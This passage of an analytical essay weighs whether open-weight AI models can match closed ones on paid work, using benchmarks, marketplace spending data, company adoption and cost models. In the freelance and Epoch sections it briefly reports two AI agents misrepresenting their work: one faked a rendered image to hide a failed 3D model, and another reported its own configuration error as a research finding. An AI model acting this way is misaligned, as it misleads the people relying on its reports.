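The share in the fast-growing case is 50% if the lag is twelve months, the long end of Epoch's 2025 estimate for a model that fits on one graphics card. The share of spending could also be much higher than the share of work. If customers pay five times as much for a task that only the frontier can do, the 21% of tasks in the first example account for 57% of spending. As new work appears, closed developers can therefore still collect most of the revenue even if open models can do most tasks.

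### The people who gain most want the best model

Nathan Lambert thinks some users will never settle for good enough. People who rely on coding agents "will always pay more for the best", he wrote in Interconnects in June 2026, adding that $2,000 a month would be an acceptable price for the tools available then. That price is plausible because, for a programmer who costs an employer $12,000 a month, switching from a $200 subscription to a $2,000 one pays for itself if it raises the programmer's output by 15%.

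Lambert also argues that a product can get better without a smarter model. If models became as intelligent as customers could use, closed developers would make them faster or more efficient instead. Customers would then have no reason to pay more for extra intelligence, but they could still have reason to pay more for speed or efficiency.

But "always" is too strong even for programmers. In July, *Open models recap* discussed how well Kimi K3 could replace the closed models that Lambert and Brand normally used. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, found K3's code simpler and more readable than code from OpenAI's Codex, though Codex then found unusual cases that K3 had missed. Brand expected K3 to be slower to work with but still usable, and often chose GLM-5.2 for clean-up and other routine work because it was fast. Brand thought both open and closed models were already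 good enough for many coding tasks, and that further improvements mattered less there than in finding new proofs or drugs.

Lambert's June essay makes a similar distinction. A person who works with an agent all day can immediately take advantage of a better model by giving it harder work or checking it less often. A company that builds a model into a fixed process, such as sorting support requests, has to test the model and adapt its other software to it. Lambert expects such companies to look for a model that does the task well enough and then keep it, because replacing it would be expensive. Lambert says many of them would like to use open models but find that current ones still do too badly on tasks unlike those they were trained for.

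## How open models perform on tests of paid work

Premise 3 is that the thresholds of most paid tasks are within reach of open or small models. Exam questions can't test that claim because answering them isn't paid work, so several organisations have built benchmarks from real jobs. On short office tasks, the best open model now roughly ties with the best closed ones. Open models do worse on longer or less clearly defined jobs, but closed models often fail at those too.

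### Office documents

OpenAI's GDPval is the best known of these benchmarks. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine major industries, and each calls for a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a report. One task is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band that shows every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. OpenAI had experts from the relevant industries grade the results.

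Many recent scores come from a version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs itself. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, each model works as an agent with a command line and web browsing. A judge compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which, and Artificial Analysis turns the results of many comparisons into Elo ratings, as Arena does. In the first version the judge was an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, though Mozilla describes the test as expert-graded.

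The table also gives ratings on AA-Briefcase, the same firm's test of longer office projects.

| Model | Kind | GDPval-AA v2.1 (late November) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (early December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 1866 | 1796 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 1856 | 1672 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 1838 | 1811 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 1830 | 1781 |
| Qwen4-Max | closed | 1809 | 1685 |
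| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 1767 | 1669 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, but the margin of error is about 27 points either way, so the two are statistically level. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag on this test is five to nine weeks.

That may overstate K3.1 Pro's ability, because OpenAI has published a set of GDPval tasks and developers can use them to prepare their models. The ratings also don't follow general capability closely. No OpenAI model is among the fifteen highest-rated entries, although GPT-6.2 Astra shares first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with Fable 5.2.

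Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes 91 tasks from four projects, each running over several simulated weeks. The projects come with thousands of files, and a model has to find requirements hidden in them before it can write a memo or build a spreadsheet. The grading covers factual correctness, the quality of the analysis and how professional the result looks. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private, so developers can't practise on them.

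K3.1 Pro is 139 points behind the leader on this test. It is level with Fable 5.1, as it is on Raschka's general index, so the lag is again 64 days. The gap in points is very wide for a two-month lag because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in the same month as Fable 5.1.

In July, the older Kimi K3 was only 31 points behind the leading model, Fable 5, on an earlier version of AA-Briefcase. But it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, according to the firm's post *Kimi K3*. Two other leading open models, GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo, are outside the top fifteen on both tests, though Ergo came out only on 1 December.

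### What a 92-point lead is worth to an employer

Kimi K3 had been further behind on GDPval-AA than its successor is now. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it at 1668 and Fable 5 at 1760. Mozilla called this 92-point lead the largest on any Elo-rated benchmark that both models had taken. The standard formula converts it into the chance that the judge prefers Fable's work:

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) = 0.63

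A judge who saw no difference would pick Fable 50% of the time, so 63% is a real but modest preference. It doesn't measure how much better Fable's work is, though. Fable would win 63 tasks out of 100 if its files were clearly better on 26 and the judge picked it on half of the other 74, where the two models' files were equally good. It could also win 63 by laying out most of its documents a little more neatly, which many employers would hardly notice.

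If Fable is clearly better than K3 on 26% of tasks, the cost of choosing K3 depends on what is wrong with its work on those tasks. An office that produces 1,000 documents a year would get 260 worse ones. If an employee spends an extra half-hour fixing each, at $40 an hour, that costs $5,200 a year. The lead matters more when firms compete on the documents they produce. If two consultancies, one using Fable and the other K3, bid for the same contracts, and clients choose as the judge does, the one using Fable would win 1.7 contracts for every one its rival wins.

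The lead was small compared with the gains models made in 2026. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was rated 1190, so the company gained 478 points in about three months. K3 was also 174 points above GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, so the judge would prefer K3's work about 73% of the time. An employer who was satisfied with GPT-5.5's documents in the spring could have switched to an open model by the end of July and probably got better ones.

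### Whole freelance projects

Elo ratings rank models against each other, but even the best of several reports may still be unusable. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, developed it with the data company Scale AI from projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. The 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they took more than 6,000 hours and cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The average project therefore took a professional about 25 hours and earned about $600.

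People grade each agent's work against what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was new.

Each agent could spend up to 24 hours on a project and use more than 30 professional programs, plus a powerful graphics processor if the task needed one. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 still failed on about 202 of the 240 projects. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and Fable's version looked good until the graders examined the prongs holding the stone, which were crudely rounded. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used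 an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom because its 3D model was a shapeless mass.

None of the eight systems on the Center's chart is an open model, so the index offers no direct evidence for premise 3. Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in general intelligence, which suggests that K3's automation rate would be 6% to 8%. But the rate could easily be lower if K3 is worse than those two models at using unfamiliar software.

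The Center also tried replacing its human graders with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human grades for older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human graders accepted 6.3%, but it still put the models in roughly the right order. So GDPval-AA may rank models correctly even though it uses an AI judge, but its rankings don't show whether a client would accept the models' work.

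A low automation rate limits what an attempt is worth. If Fable 5 succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, an attempt at a $600 project saves the client 15.8% of $600 on average, or about $95. An attempt by Opus 4.8 saves $50. A model with half the success rate can be the better buy if an attempt costs less than half as much. But someone has to check every attempt. If checking costs $20, the client can pay up to $75 for an attempt by Fable 5 and only $30 for one by Opus 4.8, so the cheaper model now has to cost 60% less.

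### One employer's own work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing charts, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got its own Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the criteria that models meet may be the easy ones. In a trial experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who relied on that report would have drawn the wrong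 conclusion, however well it met the other criteria.

Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and that open models struggled even there. This is some of the clearest evidence against premise 3, though it comes from a few tasks at one unusual employer. It is also slightly out of date, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the day the newsletter appeared.

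A second round of tests in November included newer closed models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on several general measures, so it might also be able to make these charts. Neither open nor closed models can plan experiments yet.

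### Programming and routine computer work

Programming benchmarks usually check whether a program passes automated tests, but a change to the code can pass and still be too messy for the software's maintainers to want it. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October, grades whether a maintainer would accept the change. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 132 private tasks from open-source projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November, so even the leading closed model fails to meet a maintainer's standard about half the time.

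Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on other programming tests in the summer. Mozilla reports that it debuted in first place on Frontend Code Arena, where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it, and led in six of seven categories. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. It was further behind on FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering requests, scoring 81.2 against 86.6 for Fable 5.

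K3 also ranked first on AutomationBench-AA, which simulates routine work in business software, but it scored only 53%. The score is the share of a task's goals that a model achieves without breaking any of the task's rules. An open model can therefore lead on a kind of work and still be far from doing it unsupervised.

Developers ran most of the tests in Mozilla's comparison themselves, so the near-ties may slightly overstate how well the open models perform. But Cloutier and colleagues, who are outside users of the models, also consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. That supports premise 3 for programming tasks that closed models could already do well in early 2026.

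### Task length as a measure of the gap

METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. A 12-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

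With Mozilla's 4.4-month lag, a 12-hour horizon for closed models corresponds to about 7 hours for open ones. How much that changes the success rate depends on how steep the curve is. If models reach 80% success on tasks a fifth as long as their horizon, which is within the range METR found, the chances of success are:

| Human time for the task | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 95% |
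| 1 hour | 90% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 72% | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 38% |
| 40 hours | 26% | 18% |

The open model's success rate is at most about 12 percentage points below the closed model's at any task length. On these curves, the closed model has a 59% chance of completing an eight-hour task and the open model has a 47% chance. Few employers would say that a model with those odds can do the job, though Mozilla's summary is that both kinds of model can do tasks of under eight hours and neither can do tasks of more than twelve. At one hour, the open model is good enough for work that someone will check anyway, though it fails 16 times in 100, compared with 10 for the closed model.

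The 4.4-month figure is weakly supported, however, because of METR's long gap in testing Chinese models. Mozilla's trend line for open models probably relies on older models, and the newest could be above or below it.

Time horizons also don't predict performance on every kind of job. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better. Models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe a piece of music that a professional could write down quickly. For a design studio, the type of work is a better guide to whether a model can do it than the time it takes a person.

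### Long documents and professional polish

Open models are weaker at using very long texts. In one test, a model has to retrieve several facts scattered through a million tokens, roughly the length of eight or nine novels. According to Mozilla, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. A lawyer looking for every mention of a debt in a company's files would notice that difference, but someone summarising a ten-page contract probably wouldn't. Artificial Analysis found a smaller difference on AA-Briefcase, whose projects contain thousands of files, though the models it tested were newer.

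Lambert noticed the same weakness in practice. He has to clear an open model's context and start again more often than he does with Claude or Codex. Each restart takes time because the user has to explain the task again.

Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 is less polished in conversation. Polish matters more in work that a client will see, such as a presentation, than in a step that feeds another program. K3.1 Pro's high rating on GDPval-AA suggests that Moonshot has since improved the polish, because a judge who compares finished documents sees their layout as well as their content.

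### How much of paid work the tests cover

All these tests cover work done at a computer, so they can support premise 3 only for that kind of work. No model, open or closed, can repair a roof or bathe a patient on its own. The tests also leave out much office work, such as finding out what a client really wants or persuading a colleague to help. In most of the tests, someone has already written clear instructions and collected the files.

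The choice of occupations also affects the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because many tasks don't need the strongest models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 difficult tasks from eleven fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate.

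The leading closed developers are well ahead of open models on GDPx. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, though their safety filters blocked some of the biology and security tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came sixth with 10.1%, and no open model on the leaderboard scored higher than that. Open models may therefore complete at most about half as many of these tasks as the leader.

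GDPx is a good test of what only the strongest models can do. GDPval's selection of tasks is closer to premise 3, which concerns most paid work, because far more people write reports than design chips. Kan and colleagues themselves say that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". GDPx becomes more relevant if "most paid work" means the work that earns most of the money.

Data on which occupations already use AI would make models look better than they are across the whole economy, because people use AI mainly for tasks where it works.

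The Remote Labor Index suggests that when Fable 5's score came out, far more freelance work was out of reach for both open and closed models than for open models alone. Fable 5 completed about 38 of the 240 projects. Judging by its general scores, an open model such as Kimi K3 might complete 15 to 20. That would leave 18 to 23 projects, or 8% to 10% of the total, that only the closed model could do. Neither model could do the remaining 84%, though that share is probably smaller now because Anthropic has released stronger models since Fable 5.

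## Which models buyers choose and what they pay

Premise 4 is that buyers will choose a cheaper model once it can do the job. In 2025 they mostly didn't. By late 2026, open models processed most of the text on two large marketplaces for AI models, but most of the money still went to closed models.

### Cheap models with few customers in 2025

OpenRouter, one of those marketplaces, lets software developers use hundreds of models from dozens of companies through a single account. It charges each host's price plus a fee of about 5%. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores.

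Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through the platform, compared with $76,000 for DeepSeek's, the most of any open developer. Closed models cost about six times as much per token. Yet the open models people used scored on average 89.6% as high as the closed ones on the science test GPQA.

An open model that scores 90% as high as a closed one can still make many more mistakes. If the closed model gets 80% of questions right and the open one gets 72%, the open model makes 28 mistakes in every 100 questions instead of 20. But these extra mistakes can't fully explain buyers' choices, because Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores.

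### The calculation behind the $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones. For each week of the summer and each closed model, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a given benchmark. Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it and recalculated the bill. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.

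The total bill on OpenRouter fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on whether the replacement was the best, the cheapest or the best-value open model. The median was 70.6%. They then applied that percentage to an estimate of everything that customers worldwide would pay in 2025 to use models through such services:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

Both numbers on the left are uncertain. OpenRouter's own revenue was only about half a percent of the $35.1 billion. The market estimate starts from the investment firm Menlo Ventures' figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumes exponential growth after that. For the total to reach $35.1 billion, spending in the second half would have had to be three times as high as in the first. If spending had stayed level, the saving would have been about $12 billion. Two other ways of estimating the market gave larger totals,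 and savings of up to $48 billion.

OpenRouter's customers may also be unusual. They chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so Nagle and Yue think buyers elsewhere use open models even less and could save even more. But the data leave out chatbot subscriptions and companies that run open models on their own machines.

The 70.6% probably overstates what a typical buyer would gain, because the calculation assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a task and that benchmark scores measure everything the buyer cares about. It also ignores the cost of switching, as Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, points out. (Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.)

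Some of the saving didn't require open models. Nagle and Yue calculated that if every open model disappeared and its users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%. This is partly because closed developers also sell cheap models, so a buyer who wants to save money might switch from an expensive closed model to a cheaper closed one. In CAISI's 2026 tests, the closed GPT-5.4 mini was also cheaper to run than the open DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of seven benchmarks.

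### Open models overtake closed ones in tokens

In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens were open, according to Mozilla, and seven of those eight came from China. DeepSeek passed Google in requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open models' share of tokens at 31% in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

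Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar marketplace. Open models processed 56% of its tokens in August, their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). By October their share was above 70% (heise online, 2026, *Vercel-Index*).

Agents account for much of the change. Accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step, so its average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. At that volume, a small difference in price per token adds up quickly. OpenRouter says only a few developers had models good enough for this work in January and February, and that open models became good enough later in the year.

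Most of these tokens go to light, cheap models rather than the best open ones. In the week to 7 December, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 91 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open model, processed 5 trillion. DeepSeek kept its lead even after raising its output prices in August.

Claude Opus 5.5 processed 9.8 trillion tokens that week, about twice as many as K3.1 Pro, even though it costs twice as much per token and the two models are level on GDPval-AA, the test of office documents. So buyers who want a very capable model still often pay for a closed one when an open one looks about as good. Buyers at the cheap end of the market behave much more in line with premise 4.

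### Why spending gives a different answer

Suppose a company sends 80 million tokens to an open model at $0.10 per million and 20 million to a closed model at $1 per million. It spends $8 on the open model and $20 on the closed one. The open model accounts for 80% of the tokens but only 29% of the spending.

The real figures look similar. On Vercel's marketplace, open models had 56% of tokens in August but only 14% of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. On OpenRouter, closed models still take nearly three-quarters of every dollar. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens shows how much more a closed token costs on average:

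| Marketplace and date | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, summer 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 times |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 times |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 times |

Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter has risen about sixfold since the summer of 2025, but closed developers have not lost revenue there, because the whole market grew. From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on the platform increased 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold. Closed models now receive nearly three-quarters of that spending, so customers must be spending at least six times as much on them as in January, even if closed models received all of it then. Growth in spending may be slowing, though. Since early October, weekly spending has not kept pace with the number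 of tokens.

The average price fell by 84% over the same months, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million paid tokens. Customers switching to cheaper open models explains only 28% of that fall, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Caching explains 33%. When an agent sends the same file again, the host can reuse its earlier work and charges about an eighth as much for those tokens. Another 16% comes from customers sending more input relative to output, since input is cheaper.

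Token counts exaggerate how much work has moved to open models. Agents sent 79% of the tokens in November but made 21% of the requests and accounted for 54% of the spending. Some tokens also cost nothing. A free version of NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Ultra was among OpenRouter's ten most-used models in early December.

Spending is the better measure of whether closed developers can still charge a premium, but it is a poor guide to how many tasks open models do. A company could give nine-tenths of its tasks to a very cheap model and still spend most of its budget on the remaining tenth.

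### Direct sales

OpenRouter is still a small part of the market. It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, which at $0.14 per million tokens comes to at most $35 million a week, or $1.8 billion a year. Anthropic alone had revenue of more than $65 billion a year by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Most of that money does not pass through OpenRouter, so closed models' share of all spending is probably well above three-quarters.

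Much of the use of open models also happens outside OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. OpenRouter reached only about 36 trillion a day in late November.

Businesses that pay for closed models often don't choose the best one. The investor Tunguz cites data on Claude Fable 5 from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers used and 11% of what they spent on Anthropic. This supports the idea that many tasks need less than frontier capability, but most of the buyers who chose a lesser model stayed with a closed developer.

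Tunguz also expects a company to keep a model once it does a valuable job well, so each new frontier model should win less business than the one before. Tunguz makes exceptions for designing the structure of large software systems and planning their security, where buyers have good reason to pay for the best model.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Some well-known American companies have put open models into their products. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation of three of them: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists price, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons companies adopt Chinese open models.

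Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", as Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported.

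A small difference in price matters when a company needs so many summaries. If each summary took 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it would cost 1.2 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that price, 250,000 summaries a day would cost $3,000, or about $1.1 million a year. A mistake in one summary may do Airbnb very little harm, so the argument about paid work applies best to routine work like this.

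DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families whose computing and operating costs came to at least $5,000 each. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang as saying that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" as well as a "cheaper cost". Fortune adds that the start-up Lindy had reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek V4.

Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on an open base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Customers may not know that they are using an open model in such cases, so surveys of them could undercount the use of open models.

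Spending figures can miss these cases too. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not paid any Chinese developer. They pay for computing instead, so their use of open models doesn't appear in the developers' revenue or in OpenRouter's counts. Use of open models is therefore higher than any of the published shares, though nobody knows by how much.

The committees chose only three companies, out of worry about Chinese technology, so the sample is not representative. Their report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work, which would limit buyers' choices whatever the price. But the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery thinks companies will ignore such worries to reduce their initial costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If he is right, security concerns will slow adoption only where the law restricts the use of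 Chinese models.

### Why buyers stay with closed models

In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, more developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both. But open models reached production, where they serve real users, 12 percentage points less often than closed models did.

Mozilla blames the tools for running open models and not the models' capability. The 1,411 developers who answered the question about obstacles named these most often:

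| Obstacle to using open models | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High computing or infrastructure costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |

Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. That fits Mozilla's explanation, but developers' opinions are weaker evidence than a test of the models on their work. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source software, so it has an interest in the result.

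Most of the obstacles in the table are worse for a company that runs the model itself. A small firm that rents a server for $5,000 a month but uses the model for only an hour a day would still pay for the other 23 hours, while a customer of a hosted service pays only for the tokens it uses. Using an open model through a hosted service avoids much of this cost and leaves maintenance to the host.

A host may not solve the compliance problem, however. According to Mozilla, closed models usually come with the security paperwork large organisations require. This includes an independent audit of how the company protects data (SOC 2) and the arrangements hospitals need under the American health-privacy law HIPAA. Many closed developers also promise not to keep customers' data. A hospital that downloads an open model keeps its data in-house but must itself show that the whole system meets the rules.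 Nagle and Yue add that an established supplier gives the customer someone to hold responsible when things go wrong.

Closed developers also sell products built around their models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic's annual revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since the general release of Claude Code, its programming agent, in May 2025. They say such tools are one reason they use Fable 5 themselves. A programmer who likes Claude Code will not switch just because another model's tokens are cheaper.

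Switching also costs money, because people write prompts and software to suit one model. Nagle told Eastwood that a move to an open model may save money eventually but "in the short run it will be costly". Suppose switching takes $30,000 of engineers' time and cuts the monthly bill by 80%. A company that spends $10,000 a month recovers the cost in less than four months. One that spends $1,000 a month needs more than three years, and both models will be long out of date by then.

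The difficulty of switching models also varies within a company. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Where switching is easy, buyers can change models as prices change, and they can return to a closed model just as easily.

Other buyers stay with closed models because of a mistaken belief or a habit. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open model would expose their private data to competitors, although a company can run one entirely on its own servers. They also mention managers who choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. These reasons should matter less as more companies use open models successfully.

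### What a failure costs

Quality on hard cases can also justify a higher price. Suppose an open model costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed one costs $1.00 and succeeds 90% of the time. If each failure costs the buyer F dollars, the average cost of a task is:

- open model: 0.20 + 0.20 × F
- closed model: 1.00 + 0.10 × F

The two models cost the same overall when F, the cost of a failure, is $8. The closed model costs $0.80 more per task and prevents one failure in every ten tasks, so preventing each failure costs $8.

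| Cost of a failure | Open model, average per task | Closed model, average per task |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.40 | $1.10 |
| $8 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| $20 | $4.20 | $3.00 |
| $100 | $20.20 | $11.00 |

At $40 an hour, $8 pays for 12 minutes of an employee's time. The open model costs less overall if an employee can spot and fix a bad summary in two minutes, but the closed model, even at five times the price, costs less overall if a failed software change takes half an hour to find and repair.

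The break-even point changes with price and reliability. If both prices fall by half, it drops from $8 to $4, so the closed model becomes the better choice for more tasks even though it still costs five times as much. Better reliability has the opposite effect. If both models fail half as often, on 10% and 5% of tasks, the closed model prevents only one failure in twenty tasks, and the break-even point rises to $16.

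Agents complicate the comparison because each attempt can use a huge number of tokens. If a job needs ten times as many tokens from both models, with the same success rates, the closed model costs $8 more per attempt and the break-even point is $80. This may help explain why so much agent usage shifted to cheap models in 2026. In early January, tokens used by agents on OpenRouter cost $1.00 per million, compared with $0.82 for tokens used by people. By the week of 9 November, the prices were $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for people. Caching also accounts for part of that difference.

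### Using cheap and strong models together

Buyers can use more than one model by routing, which means sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. The software company Databricks, for example, sells a feature called Smart Routing that picks a model for each coding task, and advertises frontier quality at 30% lower cost.

A router can estimate how hard a request is before any model tries it. The estimate might come from simple rules, such as sending every contract to the strong model, or from a small model trained on earlier requests. Alternatively, the router can send each request to the cheap model first and pass it to the strong model only if the result fails a check. This works best when results are easy to check, as with a program that has automated tests.

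With the same two models as before, suppose a free test catches every failure. The open model tries all tasks and solves 80%. The closed model then tries the other 20% and solves half of them. Those tasks are harder than average, so its usual 90% would be too optimistic. Together the models solve 90% of the tasks, as many as the closed model alone, at an average cost of:

$0.20 + 0.20 × $1.00 = $0.40

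The company pays 60% less than it would if it sent everything to the closed model. The closed model handles a fifth of the tasks but accounts for half the spending, so if many companies routed tasks this way, open models would have a much larger share of tasks than of spending.

The saving depends on how many of the open model's failures the test catches. If it catches only half, the closed model gets 10% of tasks and solves half of those. The success rate falls to 85% and the average cost to $0.30. Using the closed model alone would then be cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $14.

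Routing is also harder inside a long agent job, because a model that takes over halfway has to read everything that has happened so far. Reading an average agent request of 86,200 tokens costs about 34 cents at Opus 5.5's input price. If Opus had worked on the job from the start and had most of that text in its cache, the same request might have cost about 4 cents. Using one model for the whole job can therefore be cheaper than switching at every difficult step.

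## Whether only scientific breakthroughs need the strongest models

Premise 5 is that scientific breakthroughs will be the main tasks left for the strongest models once cheaper models have taken over the work they can do. This could be false if weaker models can make breakthroughs too, or if plenty of other work also needs the best model. Most of the evidence about breakthroughs comes from mathematics, where AI produced many major results in 2026 and a computer can check them.

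### Which models made the discoveries of 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of six Millennium Prize Problems still open at the time. The equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's agents proved that a well-behaved flow can "blow up", meaning that some tiny part of the fluid becomes infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, running on a model that the public could not use. That is about a century of work for a single agent, and OpenAI estimates that it cost several million dollars. Another model then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

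Most later results were far cheaper. In October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. An unreleased model produced them, almost always using one agent with one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

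Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It states, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and one of OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension. The proof also settles two other well-known conjectures that follow from it (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*).

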